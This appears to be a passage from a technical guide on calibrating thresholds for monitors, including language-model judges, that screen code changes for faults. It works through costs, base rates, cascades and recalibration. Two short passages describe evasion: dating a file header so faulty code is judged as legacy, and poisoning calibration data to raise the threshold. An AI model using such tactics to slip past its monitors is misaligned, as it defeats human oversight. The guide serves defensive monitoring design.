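Using more thresholds also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If each of 20 classes has an independent chance of up to 5% of exceeding the limit, the chance that at least one does is up to 64%. To be 95% confident about all 20, the operator could allow each class a 0.25% chance of error. By Gao's rule, that takes 597 cases per class instead of 299.

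The fourth premise matters most when someone is trying to get past the monitor. An attacker might get a faulty modern change treated as legacy code, for example by adding an old date to the file header. If this doesn't make the change look more suspicious, the monitor's miss rate for such changes rises from 25% to 63%, because it judges them against the legacy threshold. The operator can reduce this risk by classifying code from records that the author cannot edit, such as the repository's history, and by using the stricter modern threshold for untrusted authors.

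Even when false positive rates are equal across classes, the miss rate can be higher in a class where the monitor discriminates poorly. The operator should therefore audit the labels, then measure misses as well as false positives in a class before giving it its own threshold.

### Equal false positive rates or lowest cost

Equal false positive rates are not always the right goal, because a false alarm and a miss can have very different costs. Let p be the probability that an artifact is faulty, given everything the monitor can see. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

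p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule to flag when:

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being faulty, or about 4.8%. The rule sets one cut-off for the probability, but the corresponding score differs between classes. When scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the cheapest threshold lies this many standard deviations above the mean score of sound artifacts:

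d'/2 + ln[(1 − π) × C_FA ÷ (π × C_miss)] ÷ d'

Here π is the fraction of changes in the class that are faulty. Suppose 1% of modern changes and 4% of legacy changes are faulty, d' is 3 in both classes, and a miss is again as bad as 20 false alarms. The table gives losses in units of one false alarm.

| Class | Goal | False positives | Misses | Cost per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | False positive rate of 1% | 1% | 25% | 60 |
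| Modern | Lowest cost | 2.1% | 17% | 54 |
| Legacy | False positive rate of 1% | 1% | 25% | 211 |
| Legacy | Lowest cost | 5.9% | 7.5% | 117 |

On modern code, the two goals lead to similar costs. On legacy code, keeping the false positive rate at 1% nearly doubles the cost, because faults are common enough there to justify more false alarms.

The cost rule requires an accurate probability, and a monitor's stated confidence may not be one. Suppose a monitor's 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1, is accurate on a test set in which half of the changes are faulty. If only 1% of live changes are faulty, the prior odds are 99 times lower, which reduces the odds of a fault to 1 to 11 and the probability to 8.3%. That is still above the 4.8% cut-off, so the operator should flag the change. This correction assumes that only the prevalence of faults has changed, not the kinds of faults.

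The best argument for setting thresholds by false positive rate is that prevalence is often unknown. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), GPT-4.1 looked for hidden intentions in other models' answers, and its precision dropped sharply when prevalence fell from 50% to 5%. Berlin argues that security teams can measure harmless traffic well but cannot predict the next attacks, so they can control a false positive rate more reliably than precision. A limit on false positives also makes sense when the number of reviewers is fixed. But if an operator can reasonably estimate both prevalence and how bad each kind of error is, ignoring those estimates wastes useful information.

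### Stating the base rate in the prompt

An operator might try to adjust a language-model monitor by telling it how common faults are. In November 2026, Laubrock tested this on models that judged whether German texts were written by people or AI. The prompt gave the share of AI-generated texts as either 20% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds that a text is AI-generated by 16, so an ideal judge's odds for every text would also rise 16-fold.

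The six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, reacted too little. On Laubrock's logarithmic scale, their average shifts were 6% to 51% of the ideal. After further training, five of the six reacted too much, with shifts of 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal. The model with the largest shift multiplied its odds by more than 50,000.

When the prompt gave the share of human texts first, the average shift in the trained version of Gemma 3 4B also fell by about half, although the information was the same. The trained models shifted much more on some texts than others, which an ideal judge would not do.

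Stating a base rate did mainly shift the criterion. Between the 20% and 80% prompts, c changed by an average of 1.19, while d' changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In a third of the comparisons, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters and their task was not fault detection, so larger monitors might respond better. Until someone shows that they do, an operator has good reason to correct for prevalence outside the prompt, using the odds calculation above, and check the result on labelled cases.

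Other instructions may have too little effect. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most models judging safety kept most of their verdicts when the prompt supplied new context, though verdicts changed more often on unfamiliar material. In contrast, the verdicts of Shahriar and colleagues' vulnerability detectors often changed with the context. An operator therefore cannot predict the effect of an instruction without testing it.

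Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, is not an exact substitute for changing a threshold either. When Cacioli raised the temperature for models answering factual questions, the criterion moved, but the models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, and fewer of their answers were right.

### When no threshold is good enough

No threshold can make up for poor discrimination or missing evidence. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* found that calibrating a single threshold was simple and effective, but the quality of the underlying signal limited the result.

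Some monitors answer only yes or no. The operator could halve their false alarms by ignoring half of the flags at random, but this would also halve detection. A monitor that catches 80% of faults and flags 10% of sound artifacts would then catch 40% and flag 5%. The operator could also ask the monitor the same question repeatedly and use the number of flags as a score, but the answers may hardly vary, as Mahmud found with circuit designs.

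A monitor's stated confidence may also carry little information, as Qwen's did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Even useful scores can be too coarse. Alfano and colleagues asked language models for whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and many artifacts received the same score. With a budget of 1% of sound validation traces, Kimi K3 flagged only 0.6%, because the next lower threshold would have exceeded the budget. Their activation monitor produced finer scores and used almost all of the budget.

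*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes detectors that separated harmless and malicious prompts reasonably well overall but performed poorly when the allowed false positive rate was low. It suggests that their scores were badly calibrated, but does not test this directly. Poor calibration cannot be the whole explanation if it means only that the scores were stretched or compressed, because rescaling would not change the ranking of the prompts or the error rates achievable with the best threshold.

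It is therefore better to choose a monitor by its detection rate at the false positive rate the operator can accept. In one of Gao's exploratory tests with a 10% false positive limit, a monitor with a slightly worse overall ranking caught 81% of cases instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version tuned for a 5% limit did worse than the original, so the approach needs testing at each limit.

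### Abstention, human review and a second monitor

An operator can use two thresholds instead of one. The monitor flags artifacts that score above the upper threshold, passes those that score below the lower one, and abstains in between. The operator still has to decide what happens after an abstention, because letting the artifact go ahead by default is the same as passing it.

Sending the middle group to people is safer, but the workload depends on discrimination. Suppose the upper threshold wrongly flags 1% of sound artifacts and the lower one passes 5% of faulty artifacts. With bell curves of equal width, the middle group contains:

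| Discrimination | Sound artifacts sent to people | Faulty artifacts sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| d' = 3 | 8% | 20% |
| d' = 1.5 | 55% | 75% |

At a d' of 3, people would review about one in 13 fault-free changes. At 1.5, they would review more than half, and the monitor would save little work. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so they will miss some of the faults the monitor sends them.

The middle group can also go to a different monitor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a lightweight classifier screens every conversation and a more accurate one checks only those it flags. The first classifier can use a loose threshold because its flags do not block anyone. This design, together with other improvements, reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 while keeping similar robustness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that combining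 a lightweight monitor of internal activity with a language-model classifier gave the best accuracy with little compute.

Suppose the first monitor catches 95% of faults and flags 10% of sound artifacts, and a second, which reviews only what the first flags, has rates of 90% and 5%. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 85.5% of faults and flags 0.5% of sound artifacts. If both flag the same harmless legacy style, the combined false positive rate could be as high as 5%. The second monitor cannot catch faults that the first one missed. It is most useful when it has evidence the first lacks, such as test results or the rest of the codebase.

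### Recalibrating after a change

A new version of a monitor may give the same artifact a different score. Cisco's *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration* describes how the company uses harmless traffic to remap scores to false positive rates at each release of its security models. On the adjusted scale, a threshold of 0.5 always flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, and a threshold of 0.3 flags 1 in 100. A customer who blocks requests above 0.5 can then keep that setting when the model changes.

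Berlin tested the method on credit-card transactions. With targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the false positive rates on separate transactions were 1.02%, 0.1005% and 0.0093%. The last figure is based on 13 false alarms among 139,315 legitimate transactions. The calibration and test transactions were random splits of one dataset, so the test shows that the calculation works when traffic stays the same, but not whether it works under drift. Cisco also says that the method depends on harmless traffic staying fairly constant and does not replace monitoring for drift.

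When traffic changes, the share of artifacts flagged is an ambiguous warning. It equals:

prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

If the share of artifacts that the monitor flags doubles, faults may have become more common, which calls for investigation, or artifacts without faults may have started to look more suspicious, which calls for a new threshold. To find out which happened, someone has to label a random sample of recent artifacts, including some that the monitor passed.

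Human labels are expensive, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few of them with many from a language model. The method tracks a deployed model's error rate over time and raises an alert if the rate appears to cross a limit. In a question-answering test, the rate of false alerts stayed below the 15% target throughout. More accurate labels from the language model made the estimates more precise, but human labels were still needed to correct its mistakes.

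Recalibrating automatically on recent traffic avoids the labelling, but unnoticed faults in that traffic can raise the threshold and cause the monitor to miss more faults. Suppose 1% of the calibration cases assumed to be sound are faulty. In the worked example for modern code, a threshold that flags 1% of this mixture would be 2.68 instead of 2.33. The actual false positive rate would fall to about 0.4%, and the miss rate would rise from 25% to 37%. An attacker could raise the threshold deliberately by slipping faulty changes into the calibration data before attempting a more serious attack.
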